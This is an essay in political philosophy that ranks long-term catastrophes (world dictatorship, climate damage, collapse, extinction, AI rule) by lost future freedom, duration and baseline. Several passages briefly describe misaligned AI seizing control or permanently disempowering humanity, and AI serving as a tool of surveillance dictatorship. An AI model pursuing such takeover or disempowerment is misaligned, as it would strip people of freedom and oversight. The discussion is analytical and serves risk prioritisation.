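# Comparing civilisational catastrophes and lock-in scenarios by durability and lost future freedom

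## What is being compared, and why by freedom and durability

Some disasters would harm people who live centuries or millennia after them. The usual examples are a world dictatorship, a badly damaged climate, rule by artificial intelligence, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Governments and donors who want to prevent them have to choose which to work on, so they need a common standard of how bad each would be. One option is to compare the disasters by how much freedom each would take from future people, how long the loss would last, and whether it would leave some groups lastingly less free than others.

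Imagine three futures. In the first, a dictatorship rules the whole world for a thousand years. In the second, the climate stays damaged for ten thousand years. In the third, an AI system that nobody can switch off governs the human race, which otherwise goes on living. To judge which is worst, we can compare how much freedom people lose in each and for how long. The dictatorship probably takes more from each person each year than the damaged climate does, but the climate damage lasts ten times as long. With the AI, it is hard to be sure of either quantity. Some invented figures show how a small change in an estimate can change the ranking. Suppose the dictatorship removes 60% of the freedom people would otherwise have had, and the damaged climate removes 5%. If a freedom-year is one year of normal freedom for the whole population, people lose 600 freedom-years under the dictatorship and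 500 under the damaged climate. If the climate figure is 7% instead, the loss is 700 freedom-years and the climate becomes the worse of the two. An AI that removed 30% would overtake the dictatorship after two thousand years, if it lasted that long.

Durations are as hard to pin down as severities. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. By contrast, *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) cites an estimate that most of the carbon dioxide we emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, while the remaining 20–35% can stay for thousands of years more.

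### Catastrophe, longtermism and lock-in

A civilisational catastrophe is an event or process that severely damages human civilisation worldwide, whether or not civilisation recovers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A nuclear war that killed half the world's population would be a civilisational catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants fully recovered after three centuries. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a dictatorship that lasts fifty thousand years and then falls. Schmidt and Barrett avoid the vocabulary of existential risk because they find the line between existential catastrophes short of extinction and other lasting changes in humanity's course too fuzzy to be useful. Ranking outcomes by duration doesn't require a sharp line, because it depends only on how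 long the loss lasts.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that people's wellbeing does not count for less merely because they live later, that there may be an enormous number of later people, and that some of what we do now predictably affects how their lives go. Schmidt and Barrett report estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who expect about 10<sup>14</sup> future people even if humanity never leaves Earth, which is ten thousand for every person alive now, and between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup> once they allow small probabilities of space settlement or digital minds. The exact numbers should not be relied on. Strong longtermists treat the long-run future as the top priority, while weak longtermists treat it as one priority among several. Some people look only a few thousand years ahead because they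 think humanity is unlikely to last much longer. The weak view with this shorter horizon is enough to make the puzzle above worth solving.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define "lock-in" by a drop in uncertainty, whereas in ordinary use the word suggests a condition that nobody can escape. On their definition, a feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but must still treat the weather or the exact DNA of future people as chance. Extinction therefore counts as a lock-in, and so does a case with no ruler, where many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently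 impossible.

The three Forethought researchers prefer this uncertainty-based definition to the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. The people or machines in charge may be able to make a change they dislike and still never make it. The researchers admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a society that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would listen to a new argument. Their definition also leaves open whether the thing locked in is bad, and they suggest that we might want to lock in some basic human rights.

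MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but still finds the term awkward because it suggests that change is impossible. In the cases that worry him most, the powerful could change course but won't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work either, since a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust without staying in any one state. The uncertainty definition has no clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable". He therefore uses the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has it if history could easily have gone otherwise, if the effects should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if they change the expected value of the far future.

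His preference suits a ranking because, if permanence comes in degrees, it is more useful to ask how likely a condition is to end in any given year than to argue over whether it counts as lock-in. It also helps us avoid assuming that a lock-in by itself means today's regime, or today's level of oppression, will persist. Whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might make a lasting difference to the value of the future even if, as MacAskill allows, either country's government later changed beyond recognition.

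MacAskill also makes a point about AI takeover that shows duration alone is not enough to compare outcomes. An AI that disempowered humanity, or even killed everyone, would probably build a civilisation of its own. Calling that outcome bad for the long run means judging the AI's civilisation worse than a human one by some standard of quality, which is the same type of judgement as preferring one human government to another.

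### Schmidt's case for the freedom of future people

Andreas Schmidt, a political philosopher at the University of Groningen who co-wrote the chapter with Barrett, proposes freedom as a standard. In *The freedom of future people* (2023), he defends what he calls long-term liberalism, the view that freedom should be a central goal in designing institutions, policies and social norms, and that we should often be particularly concerned with how our choices can be expected to affect the distribution of freedom in the far future. The paper first appeared as a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists a version published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 2025, whose abstract opens with the same thesis.

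Schmidt uses "freedom" to mean option-freedom, which depends on what actions a person is able to do. It requires more than the absence of interference. If no law forbids me to travel but I cannot afford to, I am not free to travel. A person's overall freedom is the total of all these options, usually with more weight given to the better ones. How to calculate that total is a separate problem.

His argument does not require freedom to be good in itself. Following the philosopher Ian Carter, he compares it with money, which people want both for purchases they have in mind and for whatever they may want later. Freedom has this all-purpose value for several reasons. People's tastes and values change over their lives by more than they expect. It makes sense to try things out before committing to a career or a partner. John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" teach something to both the people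 who make them and everyone who watches. A person with no options to reject can hardly count as an agent, and psychologists have found that people without choices fall into learned helplessness. Finally, moral uncertainty gives us some reason not to force one way of life on everybody, and a free society has a better chance of finding out which is best.

Unless somebody shows a relevant difference, people in the year 3000 will also change their minds, want to explore and be unsure about morality, so these reasons to value our freedom are also reasons to value theirs. Schmidt thinks some of the reasons get stronger with time. A social experiment that requires sacrifices has longer to produce benefits, and more people can learn from it. And societies have changed so fast over the past two centuries that, if the trend continues even a little, our descendants will want lives very different from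 ours.

The argument so far shows only that future freedom counts. Schmidt claims that it should sometimes weigh especially heavily, mainly because of the size of the future. An action that shifts the long-run level of freedom at all shifts it for a vast number of people. His candidates are close to the list at the start of this section. Persistent climate change would tie up resources in endless adjustment. A nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might leave survivors too few or too poor to recover for a very long time, and extinction ends everybody's options at once. A powerful AI might pursue goals in which human freedom has no place, or an authoritarian state might use AI to entrench itself.

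The argument from size explains why duration should matter so much, but it gives no special support to freedom, because the same multiplication would work equally well for welfare or justice. It also doesn't settle where extinction belongs in a ranking, which can be at the top or well down depending on how we value freedom. Schmidt separates two views, which he describes as a duty to "make free people" and a duty to "make people free". If freedom is something to promote, and if we have reason to bring very free people into existence, extinction is an immense loss. If freedom is something to respect in persons, then nobody wrongs the people who never come to exist, and extinction is bad mainly because of any unfreedom that precedes it.

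Schmidt's second argument is that future people might be much freer than anyone is today. Incomes and abilities have grown enormously since industrialisation, automation could release people from work they would rather not do, medicine could cut illness and early death, and the loosening of restrictions based on gender is recent and probably unfinished. This matters for the ranking because a regime that held the world at the present level of freedom for a thousand years would take half the freedom of people who would otherwise have been twice as free, even though it would take nothing measured against today.

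Such a future is uncertain, since two centuries of growth are thin evidence about the next ten centuries, and Schmidt himself says that average freedom might flatline or collapse. Some also argue that beyond some level, extra choice stops helping people or even harms them. Schmidt replies that the psychological experiments behind this view often fail to replicate and reveal little about whole lives or societies. This seems a fair reply to the claim that more choice is harmful, but a weaker one to the milder claim that the ten-thousandth option adds little. His own scheme already makes some room for the milder claim, because it counts a gain in freedom for more when it goes to someone who has less.

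### Why not rank by welfare?

Most longtermists would rank these futures by welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Schmidt and Barrett describe the standard case for longtermism as resting on beneficence, the duty to do good. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, offers another basis for concern about people in the far future. He argues that they already have a moral status as "expected persons", with some rights against us now. But welfare is still the obvious alternative to freedom as a measure, and it has two advantages.

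One objection is that if freedom matters because of what it does for people, as it does in most of Schmidt's argument, it would be more direct to measure those effects. Recording a death by famine as a loss of options seems roundabout.

The other problem is more damaging. As Schmidt notes, most measures of a person's freedom do not go below zero, while measures of wellbeing do. A world of prisoners in constant agony would therefore score about the same as a world with nobody in it. The example matters because MacAskill thinks that the sort of person who ends up as world dictator is more likely than most to be a sadist, and might torture enemies for entertainment. Anyone who believes that some lives are worse than no life at all will need to measure suffering separately from freedom.

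One argument for ranking futures by freedom rather than welfare is that it requires us to know less. To rank them by welfare, we have to forecast what people thousands of years from now will enjoy and care about, and settle which theory of a good life is correct. A ranking by freedom depends less on both, because options are useful under many different tastes and circumstances, and have some value on many moral views that otherwise have little in common. Options also let later people, who will know more about their own problems than we can, reverse a choice that turns out badly. Schmidt gives the example of a fundamentalist theocracy. There is some tiny chance that it is the best political system, but on many credible moral views it is far worse than liberal democracy, so imposing it permanently would be a terrible gamble. The advantage of ranking by freedom is only partial, because once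 better options count for more, we need a theory of value to decide which options are better.

In most cases the two standards will probably agree. Studies of existing countries find that freer societies tend to be happier, although a correlation among today's countries is weak evidence about a world state in the year 4000. The standards disagree most sharply about a possibility that Forethought's essay raises. After the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, a dictator might design the population to approve of the regime. If welfare is satisfaction, little has gone wrong, but on the option-freedom view nearly everything may have, since the subjects can do almost nothing except what they were designed to want. Some of Schmidt's reasons no longer apply in such a world. For example, a person whose tastes will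 never change doesn't need options to suit later tastes. The argument from moral uncertainty still holds, because if the dictator's values are mistaken, nobody is left who could discover it. A welfare theorist who is unsure what welfare consists of can accept that argument too.

The first step in the comparison is to choose the outcomes and the baseline future, the one to expect if the bad outcome does not happen. The next is to estimate, for each outcome, what share of baseline freedom would be missing in an average year and how likely the condition would be to end in any given year. The outcomes are totalitarian lock-in, in which a regime that controls most of social life becomes very hard to remove; misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want or should want; and climate catastrophe and collapse, with extinction as the limiting case. The third step is to ask who would bear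 the loss and whether the inequality would last. The last steps are to combine the scores, see how far the order depends on guesses, and only then choose what to do, bearing in mind that a measure against one of these dangers can make another more likely.

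## Choosing the outcomes and the future they are measured against

A list of catastrophes counts some losses twice if it mixes causes, such as climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), with the end states they might lead to, such as extinction, unrecovered collapse and lasting dictatorship. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 3%, including 2 percentage points from AI, and the chance that AI ends badly in any way at 4%, including those same 2 points. Adding the two entries gives a 7% chance of disaster, although the person believes the chance is 5%.

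This mistake is easy to make with climate change. Researchers often ask whether it is an existential risk, but Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, think the question is misguided because a threat to our existence is a matter of likelihood, and warming is a range of effects on different populations rather than a single event. They would first name what is in danger, such as humanity or global industrial society, and then ask how much climate change adds to that danger in a given scenario.

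*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. It separates the ways trouble could start, such as a misaligned system, harmful use by people or competitive pressure, from three end states: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term direction and every realistic way of regaining it, though people could still be alive and prosperous. These end states can overlap, because people might lose both their civilisation and their influence, so adding up losses requires narrower definitions. The table below therefore uses five end states that do not overlap, and its entries are possibilities rather than forecasts.

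| End state | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI kills everyone, or people use one to design a pathogen that does | Smoke blocks the sun and the last survivors die out | Mostly by worsening other dangers |
| Collapse | Failures spread through power, food and communications | Survivors live by subsistence | Failed harvests and wars bring down states |
| Lasting dictatorship | A ruler uses AI to watch and police everyone | An emergency government keeps its powers | An emergency government keeps its powers |
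| Lasting rule by AI | AI systems seize control, or people hand it over bit by bit | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Self-government with fewer options | Dependence on AI narrows people's choices, but they can still undo it | People rebuild a poorer world | Less land is habitable and adaptation uses up resources |

We can still score a cause such as AI by multiplying the chance of each end state in its column by the loss in that state, then adding the results. A ranking that includes this score shouldn't also have a separate entry for extinction from all causes. If a war led to three centuries of collapse and then two of dictatorship, we would count each period under its own end state.

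### The main classifications

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks into a grid by scope (personal, local or global) and severity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk kills its targets or cripples them irreversibly, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. The grid partly accounts for freedom, since a life sentence or permanent enslavement counts as terminal even though nobody dies. But a world dictatorship that fell after a thousand years would count as endurable, in the same cell as a loss of biodiversity. Bostrom's 2013 version extends the scope to several generations or to all of them, so it has a category for the thousand-year dictatorship, but it doesn't distinguish a loss lasting three generations from one lasting three hundred.

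Bostrom also divides existential catastrophes into four classes, according to what happens to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity might die out before reaching it, stall or collapse short of it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then fall into ruin. These classes are poorly suited to comparing freedom. A dictatorship that blocked new technology would belong to the second class and one that embraced it to the third, even if their subjects were equally unfree. A billion years of sustainable and equal life without much technological progress would also count as an existential catastrophe, as Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk*, though the people living through it might be quite free.

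In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts catastrophes by which aspects of the future they lock in. The result might be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some people want an "enforced" one and most people want a "desired" one. The entry gives *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known enforced dystopia in fiction.

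This division is useful for ranking outcomes by freedom. An undesired dystopia has no tyrant to overthrow. For instance, rival states might each keep their citizens under surveillance because the others do. Desired dystopias include the earlier case of a population designed to approve of its dictator.

Ord's scheme leaves out a dictatorship that ends after ten thousand years, because the loss is recoverable, and a mild but permanent loss, because the future keeps much of its value. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, uses an invented case to show why mild losses should be included. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future without the government is worth 100 whenever humanity survives, refusing the government gives an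 expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Anyone who counts only existential catastrophes will accept the government, even though doing so has the lower expected value.

Long but temporary losses are easiest to see in the scheme Baum, Armstrong and colleagues present in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019). They plot some attribute of civilisation against time, so a collapse followed by recovery appears as a dip in the curve. Their four classes are the status quo continued, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. The classes can overlap, as when a new technology causes a catastrophe. They leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because different ethical theories would track different attributes, and freedom could be one of them. The scheme does not classify futures by their politics. A world dictatorship could occur in any of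 the four classes, and Baum and colleagues mention mass enslavement only as one way for technology to make life worse than nothing.

To rank outcomes by freedom, it seems best to start with end states like Ord's, add AI rule and mild lasting damage, and describe each with a curve over time instead of the word "unrecoverable".

### The baseline future

The size of a loss depends on the future we compare it with. Take two invented regimes. A harsh dictatorship holds people at 40% of today's freedom for a thousand years, and a mild world government holds them at exactly today's level for three thousand. Suppose that people would otherwise have one and a half times today's freedom on average, and that the best achievable future would give them four times. The losses, in years of today's freedom, are:

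| Baseline | Harsh dictatorship | Mild world government |
|---|---|---|
| Today's freedom continued | 600 | 0 |
| Expected future | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Best achievable future | 3,600 | 9,000 |

The mild government does no harm by the first baseline but more harm than the dictatorship by the other two. We need a common unit to see this, because a higher baseline makes each freedom-year larger. For example, 1,100 years of today's freedom equal only 733 freedom-years when the baseline is one and a half times today's level.

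Using today's freedom as the baseline has the advantage that we can observe it, so nobody has to defend a forecast. But Baum and colleagues find it hard to believe that any reasonable version of the status quo will last into the distant future. They expect civilisation either to die out or to transform, and take today's rapid change as a sign that some major transformation will come fairly soon. They also note that "status quo" can mean that current conditions persist or that current trends continue. Under the second meaning, the baseline is also a forecast.

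Definitions of existential catastrophe based on lost potential, such as Ord's, come close to using the best achievable future as the baseline. Stagnation then counts as a loss, however unlikely the better future was. But nearly every realistic future falls far short of the best one, so almost all of them start to look like catastrophes, and how large a catastrophe each one is depends on whose idea of the best future we use.

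The expected future is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses it to define an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that lowers the expected value of the future by more than some large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of what immediate and painless extinction would take away. One weakness of using an average is that a small chance of an enormous future can dominate it. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, also defines catastrophe by lost expected value. In a discussion of that paper, one participant doubted that merely ruling out a small chance of colonising the galaxy counted as a catastrophe. Another was happy to call it one, even if billions of people went on living good lives.

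Even so, the expected future is the right baseline for deciding what to prevent, because it comes closest to measuring the difference that prevention would make. This baseline should exclude the outcome under study. If we gave the harsh dictatorship a 10% chance and included it in the average, the baseline would fall from 1.5 to 1.39 and the loss from 1,100 to 990, so the dictatorship would look less bad the more likely it was. Other disasters stay in, so the baseline future might itself end early. It is also worth repeating the calculation without the galactic futures, to see whether they alone determine the ranking.

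### How far ahead to count

A sufficiently distant horizon makes any temporary loss of freedom small compared with extinction, however long the loss lasts. Over a horizon of one thousand or ten thousand years, a dictatorship that removes 60% of freedom for ten thousand years removes 60% as much as extinction. Over a million years it removes only 0.6% as much, because people are free again for the remaining 990,000 years.

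The argument for a horizon of a few centuries is that evidence is thin even that far ahead. Baum and colleagues report that the United Nations projects a world population of about 9.5 to 13.5 billion in 2100. But they compare studying only the coming decades to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Several thousand years is long enough to tell a short-lived regime from a durable one and to include most of the effects of today's carbon emissions, without relying on guesses about space settlement. But it may be too short to show whether people recover from a collapse. Baum and colleagues suggest that people may be able to invent farming only in some of the warm periods between ice ages, which occur roughly every 100,000 years. Survivors who lost agriculture and didn't quickly recover it might therefore wait much longer than ten thousand years to farm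 again.

Counting all future time avoids an arbitrary cut-off date and gives people equal weight whenever they are born. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a few hundred million years, but humanity may not last that long. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing existential risk, the future is probably short if the risk is high. With a 10% chance of extinction every century, humanity would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting ten thousand years, so counting all time would give almost the same answer as stopping there. The longer horizon changes the result only if humanity becomes much safer.

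Ten thousand years is probably the best single time horizon, with a second calculation for a million years or more. If the two calculations rank the outcomes differently, the ranking depends on the horizon and should be reported that way.

### Who writes the definitions

In a paper whose first version dates from December 2021, Cremer and Kemp object that a small group of experts has built its own contested values into the study of existential risk. They describe the field's dominant outlook as "techno-utopian" and trace it to total utilitarianism (the best world has the largest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people improves it), transhumanism (exploring ways of being beyond the human has value) and strong longtermism. Few people seem to hold this combination. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes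 utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90% of the 760 members of a transhumanist association who responded were male. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they worry about relying on it alone when so much is uncertain.

Ord leaves humanity's "potential" open and proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell what threatens our potential until we have some idea of what it is, and that vague terms hide values which Bostrom at least stated openly. They would separate the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society from the scientific study of how likely catastrophes and extinction are. They suggest that specifying dystopias that most theories of value reject would be an easier start than agreeing on an ideal future. They also want citizens to deliberate about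 which risks are worth taking.

Defenders of the field answer that very different outlooks lead to the same priorities. Someone might want only for ordinary human beings to live happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and might give future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. Those future lives would still count as much as 1,000 years of lives at full weight. Some defenders add that people disagree about risks mainly because they make different predictions, and much less because they define catastrophe differently.

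The first reply works well for extinction, where Cremer and Kemp also expect broad agreement. It is much weaker for stagnation or a world without industry, which one person may see as a disaster and another as a decent future. Ranking by freedom is open to the same objection. It doesn't require a technological utopia, but people who value religious obedience or social harmony above having many options could fairly complain that the ranking reflects somebody else's values. The best response is to separate estimates of how likely an outcome is and how long it would last from judgements of how bad it is, so that people with other values can substitute their own judgements.

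### Signs of a bad list

Two outcomes overlap if the same imagined history fits both, as a dictator who rules through AI could fit both "AI" and "dictatorship". Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe as his estimate for extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe.

Baselines can shift without anyone noticing. A writer may measure extinction against a vast future among the stars but dictatorship against life today, which makes extinction come out worse before anyone has looked at the evidence. The date of the baseline can also shift. Greaves imagines a permanent totalitarian takeover in 2010 that everyone has known about ever since. Measured against the expectations of 2023, the takeover causes no loss, because those expectations already include it. The baseline therefore has to be the future that people could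 expect before the outcome happened.

A claim that an outcome is "permanent" needs to specify a time period. Greaves points out that people living just after a takeover could not be certain it would last, however secure it looked. She also describes the reverse case, in which a resistance movement keeps hoping for victory while only the regime's inner circle knows that AI has made the regime impossible to remove. Other people can dispute a statement such as "a 20% chance that the regime is still in power after a thousand years" and use it in a calculation.

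## Measuring how much freedom an outcome removes

To rank the outcomes, we need to estimate each one's freedom loss (*d*), the share of baseline freedom missing in an average year. If people under some regime have 70% of the freedom they would otherwise have had, *d* is 0.3. To estimate *d*, we must first decide what counts as freedom, and that decision can change the ranking. For example, a drought and a secret police force may both stop a farmer from leaving her village, but on some theories of freedom only the police make her unfree.

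### Whether a drought takes away freedom

Schmidt calls his ability-based account of option-freedom the Ability View. On its main rival, only obstacles that other people create reduce freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates this with a person who is unfree to leave their house if someone locks them in, but merely unable to leave if a snowdrift blocks the door.

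Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, gives the political philosopher Hillel Steiner's formula for a person's freedom as *F*/(*F* + *U*), where *F* is the number of actions nobody prevents the person from doing and *U* is the number that others do prevent. Suppose others prevent 100 of a farmer's 1,000 possible actions, so her freedom is 0.9. A drought then makes 450 of the remaining 900 impossible. Her new score depends on whether we count those 450 in *F*, in *U* or in neither.

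| Status of the 450 lost actions | Calculation | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| She is still free to do them, since no person prevents them (Steiner) | 900/1,000 | 0.90 |
| She is neither free nor unfree to do them (Matthew Kramer) | 450/550 | 0.82 |
| She is unfree to do them, since she cannot (the Ability View) | 450/1,000 | 0.45 |

If a dictator's police physically prevented the same 450 actions, all three methods would give 0.45.

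The interference view can still count some climate damage as a loss of freedom, because people cause much of climate change. Steiner and others hold that I am unfree whenever somebody else's action caused my inability, so a drought that resulted from emissions would count. For others, it depends on whether the people who created the obstacle are morally responsible for it. Friedrich Hayek counted only obstacles that people create on purpose, which would exclude nearly all climate damage. Theorists also disagree about omissions. Some say you make me unfree if you could easily shovel the snow from my door and don't, and the same reasoning could apply to rich countries that leave poor ones to cope with the heat.

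Defenders of the interference view can point out that a law against travelling wrongs even a man who is too ill to travel, because it shows a lack of respect for him. Their critics suspect ideological bias, since poverty sounds less serious than a ban if it is only an inability. But G. A. Cohen argued that poverty involves interference too, because other people will stop someone who walks out of a shop with a jacket she can't pay for.

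The Ability View seems better for comparing catastrophes. A famine removes the same options whether it follows a volcanic eruption or a war, and it would be odd if the size of the loss depended on the cause. Being at another person's mercy is a distinct wrong, which we can score separately.

Dictatorships raise a further problem because they mostly work by threat. Steiner held that a threat removes no freedom until somebody carries it out, since the person can still disobey. Ian Carter answers this by counting combinations of actions. A dissident can criticise the government on Monday or visit her sister on Friday, but she can't do both if the criticism would put her in prison. The threat removes that combination even if she stays silent and is never imprisoned.

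### Why counting options isn't enough

The simplest measure of overall freedom is the number of options a person has. Economists have shown that it is surprisingly hard to avoid. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms about menus of options:

- Any two menus with a single option give equal freedom, because neither gives any choice.
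- A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that counts the options. Their own example, as retold by van Hees (2004) in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, shows why this seems wrong. One traveller can only take a train and another can only take a blue car. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each is also offered a red car, they are still equally free by the last axiom, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other can choose only the colour of her car.

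Pattanaik and Xu took their theorem as a sign that one of the axioms should be dropped, and suspected the last one. The obvious fix is to give more weight to options that differ from each other, but several versions of this fail. One proposal measures a menu by the distance between its two most different options. A state that allowed people to voice only far-left and far-right positions would then grant as much free speech as one that also allowed everything in between. Another proposal sorts options into groups of similar ones and counts the groups, but it treats a blue train and a red bus as no more alike than a blue train and a glass of red wine.

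Van Hees tried a subtler rule, on which a new option adds more freedom the further it is from its nearest neighbour on the menu. The rule contradicts itself with only four options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A menu with only the one-week holiday gives as much freedom as a menu with only the four-week holiday. If we add the three-week holiday to both, {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. If we then add the two-week holiday, the order stays the same, because it is one week from its nearest neighbour on either menu. So {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same reasoning ranks {2, 3, 4} above {1, 2, 3}.

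Van Hees found similar contradictions with other ways of measuring the distance between an option and a menu. He notes that researchers starting from different assumptions have built consistent measures of diversity, so his results don't rule out measuring it. But they mean we should distrust any formula for variety that merely sounds sensible. A rough judgement that a regime has closed off half of the substantially different ways to live is probably the best we will get.

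### Quality, variety and Carter's measure

Most theorists also want better options to count for more. If a government bans all religions but permits a thousand new flavours of crisps, few people would say that freedom has increased, even though there are more options. Cote describes a later proposal from Pattanaik and Xu, under which an extra option adds no freedom if no reasonable person could prefer it to the options already available. Cote himself thinks the quality of options affects how valuable freedom is, but not how much of it there is. The distinction matters little here because we want to know how much of value people would lose.

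Weighting by quality is problematic because somebody has to judge the quality. Following Carter, philosophers distinguish a freedom's specific value, which comes from what it is a freedom to do, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as a freedom. Carter's example is a prisoner whose joy on the day of his release makes sense even if he has no particular plans. The philosopher Gianfranco Pellegrino disagrees, arguing that freedom only enables valuable actions to have their value and adds none of its own. If he is right, a long list of options that nobody has reason to choose is worth nothing.

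Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, recommends taking both kinds of value into account. We sometimes know that one option is better than another, and it would be silly to ignore that. But our judgements may be mistaken, and we learn from people who live in ways we disapprove of. The stronger we think these reasons for restraint are, the less weight we should give our own judgements.

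The same reasons explain why variety matters. Suppose a state allows only heterosexual marriage but offers licences in many fonts. Couples there have many options but little variety, and the choice of fonts doesn't help them if the state is wrong about marriage. Garnett still concludes that a neutral measure should give some weight to the number of options, though he admits that a fridge with five hundred identical cans of Coke is hardly better than one with fifty. For disasters on this scale, number seems the least important of the three.

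In his own measure, Carter tries to avoid value judgements. He treats every action as a movement of the body, divides space and time into a fine grid, and weights each movement by how much of the grid it and its foreseeable consequences cover. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, being able to clap adds more to my freedom than to yours. He then puts the weighted actions into Steiner's ratio. He doesn't need to treat variety separately, because similar actions tend to cover the same regions and he counts any overlap only once.

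The measure is a real quantity, which allows statements such as "twice as free", but Carter recognises that it is impossible to calculate. As a rough substitute, he would multiply the market value of a person's resources by a score for various types of freedom. Cote asks why we should multiply the two rather than add them, and whether the calculation counts resources twice. In a distant future where people could launch probes to other stars, the path of one probe might also cover so much space and time that a regime could ban all political speech and still score close to 1. This is a strong reason to use quality and variety when estimating the loss of personal options, even though both are vague.

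### Living under a master who never interferes

On all these measures, a slave with a kind owner might count as fairly free. Philosophers in the republican tradition think this misunderstands freedom. Philip Pettit, the best known of them, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Somebody dominates me to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices I am in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of my interests as I see them. By this definition, the kind owner still dominates the slave even if he never interferes. Laws can interfere with people without dominating them, as they do in a well-run democracy.

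*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the definition to a superintelligent AI that wishes us well. Such an AI would consider our interests only because it wanted to, and we could not stop it if it changed its mind. Because we could never overthrow it, as citizens can overthrow a government in the last resort, we would be in the position of pets, however well it treated us.

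Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that a perfectly good God would also have power over us that we could neither control nor remove, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should hope that God does not exist. Yet many people, including many non-believers, hope that God does exist. They must think either that domination isn't always bad or that something else can outweigh it. This reply seems right, but it is about how much domination matters and doesn't challenge the claim that people under an uncontrollable ruler lack one kind of freedom.

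A different reply explains what is wrong with domination in terms of ordinary interference. Unchecked power makes interference more likely, and people who must flatter their masters to get what they want have lost every combination of actions in which they get it without flattery. Republicans answer that a low probability of interference isn't enough to make someone free, because a wife whose husband could legally lock her in the house is subject to his power even if he would never do it.

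If freedom required interference to be impossible, though, nobody would be free, because any passer-by might stab me. Pettit therefore requires only that others be unable to interfere with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the difficulty of deciding what counts as impunity if, say, 70% of stabbings lead to a prosecution, and the worry that almost any large enough group could dominate me if its members joined forces.

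The dispute over how to define freedom is unresolved, but it matters less over long durations. Suppose a benevolent world ruler has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel or being succeeded by someone cruel. The chance of this happening within a century is 63%. Someone who cares only about actual interference therefore has a strong reason to fear lasting unchecked power. The two sides still disagree about a ruler who is certain to stay kind, and about the years before any cruelty starts.

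### The ability to change course

Collective self-government is a population's ability to change its rulers, institutions and direction. It differs from protection against arbitrary power, though the two are easy to confuse because democracies usually provide both. Suppose machines enforce a humane constitution that nobody can amend. Judges apply it predictably, no official can bully anyone, and people have plenty of options. Individuals might be safe from arbitrary treatment, but humanity could not correct any serious moral error in the constitution.

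A majority may also govern itself while oppressing a permanent minority, whose members can vote but always lose. Isaiah Berlin, who popularised the distinction between negative and positive liberty, warned that people who treat a whole society as a single free agent can end up justifying coercion in the name of freedom. We can avoid that danger by scoring self-government separately and never treating it as a substitute for individual freedom.

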